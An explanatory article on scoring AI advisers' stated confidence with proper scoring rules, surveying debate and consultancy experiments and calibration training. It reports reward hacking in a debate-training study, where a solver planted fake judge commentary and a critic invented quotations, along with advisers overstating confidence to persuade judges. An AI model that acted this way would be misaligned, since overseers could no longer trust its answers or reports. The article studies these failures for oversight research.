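# Scoring AI advisers on their stated confidence: proper scoring rules in debate, consultancy and advice

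## How debate, consultancy and scoring rules work

A proper scoring rule scores a forecaster's stated probability so that the forecaster does best, on average, by stating what it believes. Meteorologists first used such rules to grade weather forecasts, and economists later used them to find out what people believe. The rules matter for AI safety because AI systems now advise people who often cannot check the advice. A system rewarded for winning those people's agreement has a reason to sound surer than it is. If it had to state a probability for its claim, and someone scored that probability with a proper rule once the truth came out, sounding too sure would lower its score on average.

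An AI adviser might examine a software change and conclude that it is 60% likely to pass tests that nobody has run yet. The judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, cannot assess the change unaided and will decide what to believe after hearing the adviser. The adviser can tell the judge 60% or 95%. Which answer earns more reward depends on what the adviser is rewarded for.

### Debate and consultancy

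Debate and consultancy both come from research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI agents each answer a question, possibly with the same answer, and then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and names a winner. Each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning, and because one agent's win is the other's loss, each has an incentive to expose weak points in the other's case. In the paper's holiday example, one agent recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first argues that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

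The proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. For arguments that add up many weak pieces of evidence, they suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. In their design, the stated confidence is not scored separately and matters only through its effect on the judge.

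In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran debates mainly between people, as stand-ins for capable future AI systems. Each question was about a short story that the debaters had read and the judge had not. The experimenters assigned each debater one of two possible answers to defend. The judge first gave a probability for each answer. Both debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, then the judge and debaters took turns of up to 750 characters. Debaters could use up to 250 of those characters for verbatim quotes from the story. At every turn, the judge gave new probabilities, which the debaters could see, and chose whether to continue or stop.

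When the judge stopped, each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge had assigned to that debater's answer. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Leaderboards ranked participants by average score.

Consultancy is debate with only one debater, called the consultant. Michael and colleagues randomly assigned the consultant to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one. The judge and consultant took turns until the judge chose to stop. The consultant had twice as much space per turn as a debater, so that the judge had as much to read as in a debate. They designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which a model learns to produce what human raters prefer. If raters cannot tell true answers from false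 ones, they will teach the model to sound truthful whether or not its answers are true.

Consultancy is almost bound to look bad when the consultant must defend a wrong answer half the time, and later work has relaxed that requirement. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would have given, and open debate, in which one debater does the same and the other takes the opposite side. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let a proposer write its own solution and a critic decide whether to agree, and the judge then rules the solution correct or incorrect. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which judges did worse under consultancy than under debate when the consultant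 had the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues found that judges in open consultancy were equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong.

The software case is one of the open forms, because nobody has told the adviser which side to take. The adviser already leans towards the claim and can choose only how strongly to state it.

Suppose that adviser receives the debaters' reward from the 2023 experiment, and the judge adopts whatever probability it states. Saying 60% gives the adviser a reward of log₂ 0.60, about −0.74, while saying 95% gives it log₂ 0.95, about −0.07. The adviser gains 0.66 by saying 95%, whether the tests pass or fail, because the reward depends only on the judge's probability. The gain is smaller with a warier judge, but it doesn't disappear. If the judge starts at 50% and moves halfway towards the adviser's stated probability, the judge ends at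 55% or 72.5%, and the higher figure still gives the adviser 0.40 more.

Claiming 95% therefore helps the adviser as long as more confident statements move the judge further. If the judge learned that this adviser always says 95%, the judge would stop responding to the number and the adviser would lose the advantage. But the advice would also become useless, because the judge could no longer tell which claims deserve 60% and which deserve 95%. In a debate, the other side can also argue that the evidence does not support 95%, but the overstatement backfires only if the judge agrees.

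*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) models the adviser as maximising how far the judge ends up agreeing with it, and keeps that quantity separate from the judge's accuracy. The distinction matters because a judge who believes everything will nearly always be right if the adviser happens to be honest, but will give the adviser no incentive to stay honest. The paper's measure compares the adviser's score when it argues for the true answer with its score when it argues for the false one. If the judge would believe a truthful adviser with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities is about 0.29 in favour of truth. This measures the incentive to pick the right side, but an adviser that has done so can still gain by exaggerating.

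### Proper scoring rules

The adviser's reward could instead depend on the number it states and on what the tests show. The adviser believes the claim is true with probability *p* and reports a probability *r*. The outcome *x* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each pair of report and outcome. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) presents this as a game against Nature, in which the forecaster quotes a probability, Nature reveals the outcome, and the forecaster suffers the penalty. The rule is proper if, under the adviser's belief *p*, no report has a lower expected penalty than *r* = *p*. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher one.

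The oldest example is the Brier score, (*r* − *x*)². Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier, in 1950, with the first attempt at a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". John McCarthy, better known for the programming language Lisp, stated the general condition in 1956. That the Brier score meets it takes three lines. An adviser with belief *p* expects the claim to be true with probability *p*, so its expected penalty is

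*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*²

= *r*² − 2*pr* + *p*

= (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The second term of the last line depends only on the belief, and the first is zero when *r* = *p* and positive otherwise. The honest report is therefore the single best one for every belief. The misreporting penalty, (*r* − *p*)², is the expected score that the adviser loses by reporting *r* when it believes *p*.

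In the software case, honestly reporting 60% gives an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Overstating the confidence as 95% gives 0.6 × 0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.9025 = 0.3625. The difference, 0.1225, is the square of the 0.35 overstatement. The honest adviser's penalty of 0.24 comes from uncertainty, and only better information about the software could lower it.

The exaggerator may well score better on a single claim. If the tests pass, a report of 95% draws almost no penalty, while a report of 60% draws 0.16. Overstatement loses on average because it draws a penalty of 0.9025 four times in ten, so the advantage of honesty shows only over a run of scored claims. *Eliciting Probabilities* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) applies the same rule to money by paying a dollar minus the penalty. A report of 60% then pays 84 cents if the event happens and 64 cents if it does not, while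 a report of 80% pays 96 cents or 36 cents. Raising the report from 60% to 80% therefore gains 12 cents if the event happens and loses 28 cents if it does not. For an agent whose belief is 60%, the expected loss is 4 cents, which is the square of the 0.2 overstatement, in dollars.

The logarithmic score is the other rule in common use. It is the logarithm of the probability that the adviser gave to whatever happened, so higher is better. (The literature uses both sign conventions, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out.) The expected score is *p* ln *r* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*). Its slope in *r* is *p*/*r* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*), which is positive below *r* = *p*, zero there and negative above, so the log score is strictly proper too. The misreporting cost is

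*p* ln(*p*/*r*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*)).

If the adviser believes 60% but reports 95%, its expected score drops from −0.673 to −1.229, a loss of about 0.56 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The table gives the losses for other reports by the same adviser.

| Report, when the belief is 60% | Expected Brier penalty | Brier misreporting cost | Log misreporting cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
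| 60% | 0.2400 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.2500 | 0.0100 | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.2800 | 0.0400 | 0.10 |
| 95% | 0.3625 | 0.1225 | 0.56 |
| 99% | 0.3921 | 0.1521 | 1.18 |
| 100% | 0.4000 | 0.1600 | infinite |

At 95%, the expected penalty for exaggerating is four or five times as large under the log score as under the Brier score. That ratio doesn't measure strictness, because multiplying a scoring rule by any positive constant doesn't change the best report, so a protocol's designer can make either penalty as large as desired. Both penalties are small for small exaggerations, but they grow differently as the report nears certainty. The Brier penalty keeps rising but has a ceiling. For this adviser it is 0.16 at 100%, less than 0.04 more than at 95%. The log penalty grows without limit, because a forecaster who is certain and wrong receives an infinite penalty, as *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical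 Prediction Training* (2018) notes. That deters false certainty, but one such mistake would swamp every other score in a record. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use log scores in their theory but recommend Brier scores in practice, to avoid the infinities.

Both costs are instances of a general result in *Trustworthy AI* (Wu, 2025). Every proper rule corresponds to a convex curve that gives an honest forecaster's expected reward at each belief. If the forecaster reports something else, the expected reward is given by the straight line that touches the curve at the reported probability. The misreporting cost is the gap between the curve and this line at the true belief. For the dollar payments above, at a belief of 60%, the curve is at 0.76 and the line that touches it at 95% is at 0.6375, so the gap is again 0.1225.

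Plausible-looking rules can fail this test. Suppose the penalty were the plain distance between report and outcome, without the square. An adviser that believes 60% would expect a penalty of 0.48 for reporting honestly, 0.41 for saying 95% and 0.40 for claiming certainty, so the rule would reward overstatement. Scoring the adviser only on whether it was right or wrong is less harmful, but it doesn't reward honest confidence either. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives this as a standard example of a rule that is proper without being strictly proper, because the score depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls. The adviser expects to be wrong four times in ten whether it reports 60% or 95%. It therefore has no reason to avoid 95%, and the slightest reward for persuading the judge will lead it to overstate its confidence.

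### Three things that can be scored

A protocol may produce several probabilities, and attaching a proper rule to one of them does nothing for the honesty of the others.

Michael and colleagues scored the judge's belief against the truth. Apart from a penalty for extra rounds, their rule for the judge is the log score, which gives the judge a reason to report honestly and to resist unsupported claims. Each debater's score depends on the probability the judge gives to that debater's answer, whether or not the answer is correct. If answer A is correct and the judge ends with 90% on answer B, the judge scores log₂ 0.1, about −3.3, while the debater who argued for B scores log₂ 0.9, about −0.15.

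A protocol can also score the adviser's own probability for a claim about the world. In the worked case, the adviser says how likely the tests are to pass, and the test results determine its penalty. Of the three arrangements, only this one directly penalizes the adviser for overstatement.

A protocol can also score the adviser's forecast of what the judge will conclude. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) build a mathematical model in which each debater answers with a number between 0 and 1. A debater's score is the distance between its opponent's answer and the judge's final belief, minus the distance between its own answer and that belief. Suppose one debater says 0.95, the other says 0.60, and the judge ends at 0.90. The first debater earns 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 and the second loses the same amount, regardless of what the tests later show. Kovařík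 and Carey chose this scoring deliberately, because they study when the belief of a careful judge with limited attention will track the truth. When it does, forecasting the judge's belief is the same as forecasting the truth. Evan Hubinger's proposal of AI safety via market making, as Michael and colleagues describe it, also trains one model to predict what a human judge would believe after hearing every argument, while another produces the arguments that shift the prediction most.

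A strictly proper rule applied to a forecast of the judge's verdict rewards the adviser for reporting its belief about the judge, not about the world. Suppose the adviser believes that the tests are 60% likely to pass and that the judge is 90% likely to accept the claim. Under a Brier score on the judge's verdict, the honest report is 90%, and reporting 60% would raise the adviser's expected penalty by 0.09. Scoring against the verdict is easy to confuse with scoring against the truth, because for many questions the only available record of the truth is someone's verdict. If that verdict comes from the judge the adviser has just addressed, a score meant to measure the adviser's belief about the world measures its forecast of the judge instead.

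### Two senses of calibration

The word calibration is used in two senses. It usually describes a track record. Michael and colleagues count a judge as perfectly calibrated if answers given with X% confidence are correct X% of the time. They measure departures from this by sorting judgments into bins ten percentage points wide and comparing confidence with accuracy in each. In this sense, a single report of 60% is neither calibrated nor uncalibrated. Calibration sometimes means instead that an adviser's report matches its belief. That can be true or false of a single report, and truthfulness is a clearer name for it.

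An adviser can be calibrated or honest without being both. Suppose it faces two sorts of claim in equal numbers, and correctly believes that the first sort are 90% likely to be true and the second sort 30% likely. If it says 60% every time, it is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the claims are true. But none of its reports match its beliefs, and the judge cannot tell which claims are more likely to be true. Its expected Brier penalty is 0.24 per claim, compared with 0.15 if it reported 90% and 30%. Wu observes that none of the previously known measures of calibration error was perfectly truthful, and constructs some that are. A low calibration error is therefore weak evidence that an adviser has reported what it believes.

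In the opposite case, an adviser is sincerely 95% confident in claims that are true only 60% of the time, so it is truthful but badly calibrated. Its average Brier penalty is 0.3625, the same as that of the adviser that believed 60% and exaggerated, so the scores alone don't distinguish a sincere mistake from a false report. This matters a good deal to anyone who hopes to judge honesty by the scores, but hardly matters to someone who only wants better probabilities, because the rule rewards both advisers for moving their stated confidence toward 60%.

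### Positions in dispute

The proof that honest reporting maximizes an adviser's expected score assumes that the adviser's only goal is to maximize that score, that it must give a report, that the report does not affect the outcome, and that someone correctly determines whether the claim is true.

- The case for scoring is that a penalty tied to the truth gives an adviser a reason for honesty that no amount of approval from an uninformed judge can supply.
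- Irving and colleagues' design implies that an opponent is deterrent enough, because the other debater profits by exposing an exaggeration.
- A rival view holds that debaters need truthful incentives of their own, and Wu lists how to provide them as an open question.
- One objection is that the stated number also persuades the judge, so an adviser will accept the penalty whenever approval is worth more.
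- Another is that people act on advice, which changes both what happens and what anyone later gets to observe.
- Advisers may also learn to protect their scores by hedging, by staying silent or by answering wrongly on purpose.
- Some doubt that the settlement of claims can be kept out of the advisers' reach.
- Even an honest number may fail to restrain a judge who responds mainly to the argument around it.

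## What debaters and consultants do when only persuasion pays

Language models that debate each other greatly overrate their chances of winning, even when they gain nothing by doing so. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports 60 debates on six policy motions among ten models released in 2024 and early 2025. In each debate, both sides wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, the model privately stated its chance of winning as a bet from 0 to 100 and gave its reasons.

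Only one side can win, so the two sides' bets should average 50%. The opening bets averaged 72.9%, and the average rose to 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% after the closing speeches. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finally claimed at least a 75% chance of winning. If two opponents both report 83.3%, their average Brier penalty is 0.36 whoever wins, compared with 0.25 if both say 50%. That 0.11 difference is nearly as large as the increase in an adviser's expected penalty when it believes 60% but says 95%.

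The models' average bet rose from 64.1% to 75.2% even when they debated copies of themselves and were told that the opponent was equally capable, so an assumption that they faced weak opponents can't fully explain their overconfidence. Telling them that their chance of winning was exactly 50% lowered the average opening bet to 50.0%, but it still rose to 57.1% by the end. Prompting them to consider why the opponent might win limited the rise to about three points. People are somewhat overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which American college debaters put their chances at 65% on average, though their estimates varied much more than the models' did.

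This is good evidence of poor self-assessment but little evidence of deliberate overstatement, because the bets were private and a high bet could not impress anyone. In a variant where the opponent could see the bets, the opening average was 63.5%, almost the same as in private. Models sometimes gave a numerical estimate in their private reasoning. The bet differed from that estimate in 9.4% of such cases in the main debates and in 20.4% when bets were public, usually because the bet was higher. Some of these mismatches may be bluffs, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect what it believes.

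The debaters bet on whether they would win, and a debater can expect to win with a case it thinks is false. Prasad and Nguyen could not establish who had won, because their AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes contradicted themselves. The average bet shows that the debaters were too confident as a group, but not which ones were.

### The case for relying on an opponent

If an opponent is enough to deter overstatement, as Irving and colleagues' design implies, these problems need not matter much. Training on the judge's verdicts should make overstatement rarer, whether it comes from poor self-assessment or from a wish to persuade. Unlike scoring, relying on an opponent doesn't require anyone to find out the truth later, so debate could cover questions that no test or future event will settle.

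How well an opponent deters exaggeration depends on how often the opponent's attacks succeed. In the software case, the warier judge ended at 72.5% after a claim of 95% and at 55% after an honest claim of 60%. Suppose a successful attack lowers that judge's confidence to 30%. Under the debaters' log reward, the adviser gets −0.46 for an exaggerated claim if the attack fails, −0.86 for an honest claim if the attack fails, and −1.74 for either claim if it succeeds. If attacks on honest claims never succeed, exaggeration gives the adviser a lower average reward than honesty once more than 31% of attacks on exaggerated claims succeed.

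The threshold rises if the opponent can also defeat honest claims. If it defeats an honest 60% claim 20% of the time, it has to defeat the 95% claim 45% of the time to remove the advantage of exaggerating. If it defeats both equally often, exaggerating remains advantageous unless the opponent succeeds every time. An aggressive opponent therefore deters exaggeration only if the judge can tell sound objections from empty ones.

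### How often false claims succeed

Experiments on debate have mostly tested whether an adviser can get a judge to accept a wrong answer, which is a coarser measure. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, and collected 413 debates and consultancies. The study applied a proper scoring rule only to the judges, and their pay did not depend on their scores.

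Judges chose the right answer in 84% of the debates between people and 74% of the consultancies. Consultants defending a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, while debaters defending one won only 16% of the time. Debate lost this advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who did better when it defended a wrong answer (87%) than when it defended a right one (74%), so an opponent probably could not help much.

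The judges' own scores showed a similar pattern. They averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, including the penalty for extra rounds. A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped would have scored −1, so the average judge would have done better to ignore a human consultant. Even with a proper scoring rule, judges in human debates were overconfident at the top of the scale. Judgments they made with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time.

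Despite the competition, at least one debater who was defending a correct answer lied on purpose, thinking it would help. Judges usually ruled against a debater when they noticed an obvious lie, although they were not instructed to.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the advisers, with the same kind of reading questions. To make a model more persuasive, the researchers had it write up to 16 versions of each argument and had a second model pick the one most likely to convince a judge. Human judges reached 88% accuracy in debate and 78% in consultancy, while model judges reached 76% in debate and 54% in consultancy.

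The trend in their results matters more for deterrence than the averages do. As debaters became more persuasive, judges became more accurate, because debaters gained more when they had the right answer. Judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, because the gain went mainly to consultants with the wrong answer. If that pattern held generally, competition would give advisers who want approval a reason to pick the true side. But the debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotes were genuine. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without this check a debater could invent a different story and the judge couldn't find out.

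Judges with strong opinions are a harder test. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o played the advisers. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over the debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over the consultancies. Their Brier scores were 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. The consultancy score was again worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. The judges were overconfident under both protocols, especially when they said they were more than 80% sure.

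| Experiment | Advisers | Judges | Accuracy in debate | Accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | People | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | Language models | 76% | 54% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | People | 70% | 60% |

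The session counts in the COVID-19 experiment also show that facing an opponent roughly halved the success of false claims and reduced the success of true ones by less. Consultants arguing for the false side ended with the judge's agreement in 63% of sessions, compared with 30% for debaters on that side. On the true side, the rate was 84% for consultants and 70% for debaters.

It is unclear whether refutation explains why debate helps judges. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that training debaters to win raised judges' accuracy by four percentage points, while training consultants to win did not raise it. But when judges read arguments from two consultants who defended opposite answers without seeing each other's case, their accuracy came close to the 77% reached with debate. Either the debaters refuted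 each other badly or the judges gained little from the refutations. In both cases, most of the benefit came from hearing two sides. This can correct a judge's beliefs without exposing any particular overstatement, so it doesn't support the argument that debate deters overstatement by exposing it.

### Advisers that choose their own side

Many of the wrong answers in these experiments came from advisers assigned to defend them. When an adviser in actual use defends a wrong answer, the answer will more often be its own. Kenton and colleagues approximated this in 2024 by keeping only the sessions, across nine tasks, in which the adviser's assigned answer matched the one it gave when asked directly. The adviser, Gemini Pro 1.5, was right on 88% of questions where it could read an article that the judge could not, 84% of questions without an article, and 71% of questions with images.

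When an opponent argued for the other answer, judges rejected far more of the adviser's wrong choices than in consultancy, but they also rejected more of its right ones. On questions where the adviser had no hidden article to draw on, the weaker judges did little or no better with debate than when they answered without help.

Elasky and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with newer models and a critic that was free to agree. In three of five pairings of adviser and judge, the critic cut the rate at which judges endorsed wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. In the other two pairings, the critic had no measurable effect. Further rounds of rebuttal after the first critique added almost no benefit.

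In both failures, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked less for itself once a critic had spoken. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, had done its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed from consultancies, but in only 16–31% when a critic was present. Judges of this kind treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise, so an objection influenced them whether or not it was sound. Elasky and colleagues regard this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings.

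### What an adviser gains by telling the truth

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call their measure of the adviser's incentive to argue for the truth the Agent Score Difference. It is

ln *p*ₜ − ln *p*ₗ,

where *p*ₜ is the probability the judge gives the true answer after hearing the adviser argue for it, and *p*ₗ is the probability the judge gives the false answer after hearing the adviser argue for that instead. The two figures come from separate sessions and need not add up to 1.

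In debate, the more probability the judge gives the true answer, the less is left for the false one. If identical debaters speak simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever of them has the true answer, so giving the truth 80% leaves 20% for the lie. The difference is then ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, compared with the earlier 0.29 for probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. In consultancy, only the judge's own doubts limit the probability given to a lying adviser's answer.

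In their test, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a Brier version of the measure, which simplifies to 2(*p*ₜ − *p*ₗ). Four forms of consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37, so a consultant that switched from the truth to a lie lost only 14 to 18 percentage points of the judge's belief. Four forms of debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, or 68 to 71 points. But a judge with no adviser scored 1.24, or 62 points, so most of the incentive to be truthful in these debates came from what the judge could work out alone.

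Consultancy did much worse than no advice, and worse than a protocol in which the judge read one argument and asked no questions (1.23). Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that the conversation itself made the judge easier to manipulate, but their prompts could also explain the difference. They told consultants that their sole goal was to convince the judge and that their arguments did not have to be correct. They gave advisers in the single-argument protocol the debaters' prompt, with instructions to argue hard for the assigned answer but nothing excusing incorrect arguments. The test was also small, with 100 school mathematics problems and GPT-4o-mini as the only judge.

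### Training advisers against a judge

All but one of these experiments used advisers without further training, or selected their most persuasive arguments. Training is a harder test, because a model rewarded by a judge has thousands of chances to find errors the judge makes. Researchers call exploiting such errors reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment on whether an opponent prevents it. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.

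Researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was the judge and stayed fixed during training. In the baseline, the trained model wrote a solution and the judge ruled on whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which attacked the solution before the judge ruled. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight separate verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remainder, apart from penalties for format and length. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement.

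Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer who lacks the correct answers can't see when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

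The baseline solver learned to give blatant false assurance by using authoritative language, declaring problems flawed, and inserting commentary in which it posed as the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained this fake commentary, and by 60% nearly all of them did. The judge's written evaluations meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic present, the solver did not develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

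Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. It was instructed to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but the reward favoured objecting. If all eight verdicts go to a correct solution, the critic gets no reward for endorsing it. If a quibble turns two of those verdicts against the solution, the critic gets 0.25. The critic learned to point out steps that the solver really had skipped, and also to nitpick the wording of problems.

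This got worse when the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. The critic then invented quotations, falsely accused the solver of misreading the question, and wrote in bold and capitals. The judge often believed the critic, so competition rewarded the critic's overstatement even though it had suppressed the solver's. Giving the solver a rebuttal made the judge more reliable and the solver more accurate, although the solver also started using capitals and making accusations.

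Even the main result depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words. They think that without some such constraint, debate training will by default teach models to exploit the judge. The drawback of the cap is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

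There are other reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. The comparison rests on three baseline runs and four debate runs. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline learning rate, which may have delayed some of the hacking. Mathematics has definite answers that a judge can partly check, and the researchers expect sound arguments to be harder to distinguish from plausible ones in subjects without such answers. The solver never stated a probability, so the experiment measured false assurance only through wrong answers and the language around them.

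### How much overstatement an opponent removes

No experiment described here compares what advisers claim with what they believe, with and without an opponent, so nobody has measured the reduction directly. The nearest substitute is how often false claims succeed. An opponent cut that rate from 40% to 16% in the 2023 debates between people and from 63% to 30% in the COVID-19 debates. These large reductions suggest that an opponent can give a judge who cannot check an adviser some protection, even without a score. But they are close to the best case. The effect was smaller or absent when the critic knew no more than the judge, and it would probably shrink if debaters could not prove that their quotations were real.

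An opponent is less able to punish a debater for exaggerating a claim that may well be true than for defending a false one. If the evidence supports a 60% chance that the software will pass and one debater says 95%, the other is rewarded more for pushing the judge towards 0% than for arguing for 60%. Neither debater gains by stating 60%, so the judge has to infer that figure from two exaggerations. The judge may still end up near it by discounting both. Something like this may have happened in Khan and colleagues' debates, where human judges were, if anything, less confident than their accuracy warranted.

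## The case for scoring a single adviser

If the software adviser's reward depended on the test results, 60% would become the answer with the highest expected reward. The adviser would have a reason to be honest even without an opponent, and exaggerating would lower its expected reward even if the judge didn't notice.

The argument applies especially well to advisers trained by reinforcement learning. In this training, a model produces many answers, a program gives each one a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the better-rewarded answers more likely. Overstating confidence lowers the reward only on average, so it can pay off on a single claim, but luck mostly averages out over the many claims scored in training. In the main experiment below, the model gave 32 answers to each of 20,000 questions, for a total of 640,000 scored claims.

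### Why a reward for correctness leaves confidence free

Developers usually train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that this scheme gives the same reward for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer, and no more for admitting ignorance than for an error. It therefore encourages a model to guess and gives it no incentive to say so.

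The reward also doesn't depend on any confidence the model states. The software adviser's expected reward would be 0.6 whether it said 5% or 95%, so correctness training neither directly rewards overstatement nor discourages it.

When Damani and colleagues asked a model trained this way how sure it was, it put nearly all its answers above 90%. Its confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. It had an AUROC of 0.50, meaning that a randomly chosen right answer had a 50% chance of having higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half.

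### Adding the Brier penalty

Damani and colleagues' remedy is to make the model state a probability *r* that its answer is right, and to subtract the Brier penalty from the correctness reward. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With *x* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*x* − (*r* − *x*)².

A right answer given with 95% confidence earns 0.9975, and a wrong one loses 0.9025. At 60% confidence, a right answer earns 0.84 and a wrong one loses 0.36.

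If the answer is right with probability *p*, the correctness part has an expected value of *p*. The expected Brier penalty, as before, is (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The expected reward is therefore

*p* − (*r* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*)

= *p*² − (*r* − *p*)².

If an adviser honestly reports its confidence *p*, its expected score is *p*². If it reports a different number, its expected score falls by the square of the difference. The software adviser, which is 60% confident, has an expected score of 0.36 if it says 60% and 0.2375 if it says 95%.

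The same formula gives the adviser a reason to look for the best answer. Suppose it has two candidate fixes for a bug, one 60% likely to work and the other 40%. If it reports these chances honestly, it scores 0.36 for the first fix and 0.16 for the second, and no choice of *r* can raise the second score above 0.16. The adviser therefore does best by recommending the likelier fix and stating its true chance of working.

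The adviser also scores higher on average if it finds out more. If it could learn for certain whether the first fix works before reporting, it would score 1 six times in ten and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.6 instead of 0.36. This is a strength of the proposal, because the judge wants the adviser to be well informed as well as honest.

The incentive to improve an answer is stronger, though, when the answer is already likely to be correct. Raising its chance of being correct from 85% to 90% adds almost 0.09 to the expected reward, while raising it from 5% to 10% adds less than 0.01. A plain correctness reward would add 0.05 in both cases. Some ways of combining correctness and confidence rewards also encourage deliberately wrong answers, as *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) demonstrates, so the combination has to be chosen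 with some care.

Damani and colleagues argue that a model can be uncertain about an answer to a maths problem, giving it a 60% chance of being right, for example, because the model has limited information and computing power, even though the answer is already either right or wrong. In training, *p* amounts to the share of right answers among cases the model cannot tell apart, so the reward should correct sincere overconfidence as well as exaggeration.

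### What the Brier penalty did in training

Damani and colleagues' main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model. They trained one version on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They gave the model eight paragraphs and removed none, one or both of the two it needed, so that it often lacked the evidence for a confident answer. They trained the other version on 15,000 maths problems with numerical answers. They tested each version on similar questions and on five or six unfamiliar sets, which ranged from trivia to graduate-level science.

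They measured calibration in ten confidence bins, much as Michael and colleagues did, and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to bins with more answers. An error of 0.37 means confidence differed from accuracy by 37 percentage points on average.

| Model and training questions | Reward | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, unfamiliar questions | Calibration error, unfamiliar questions |
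|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | With Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | With Brier penalty | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
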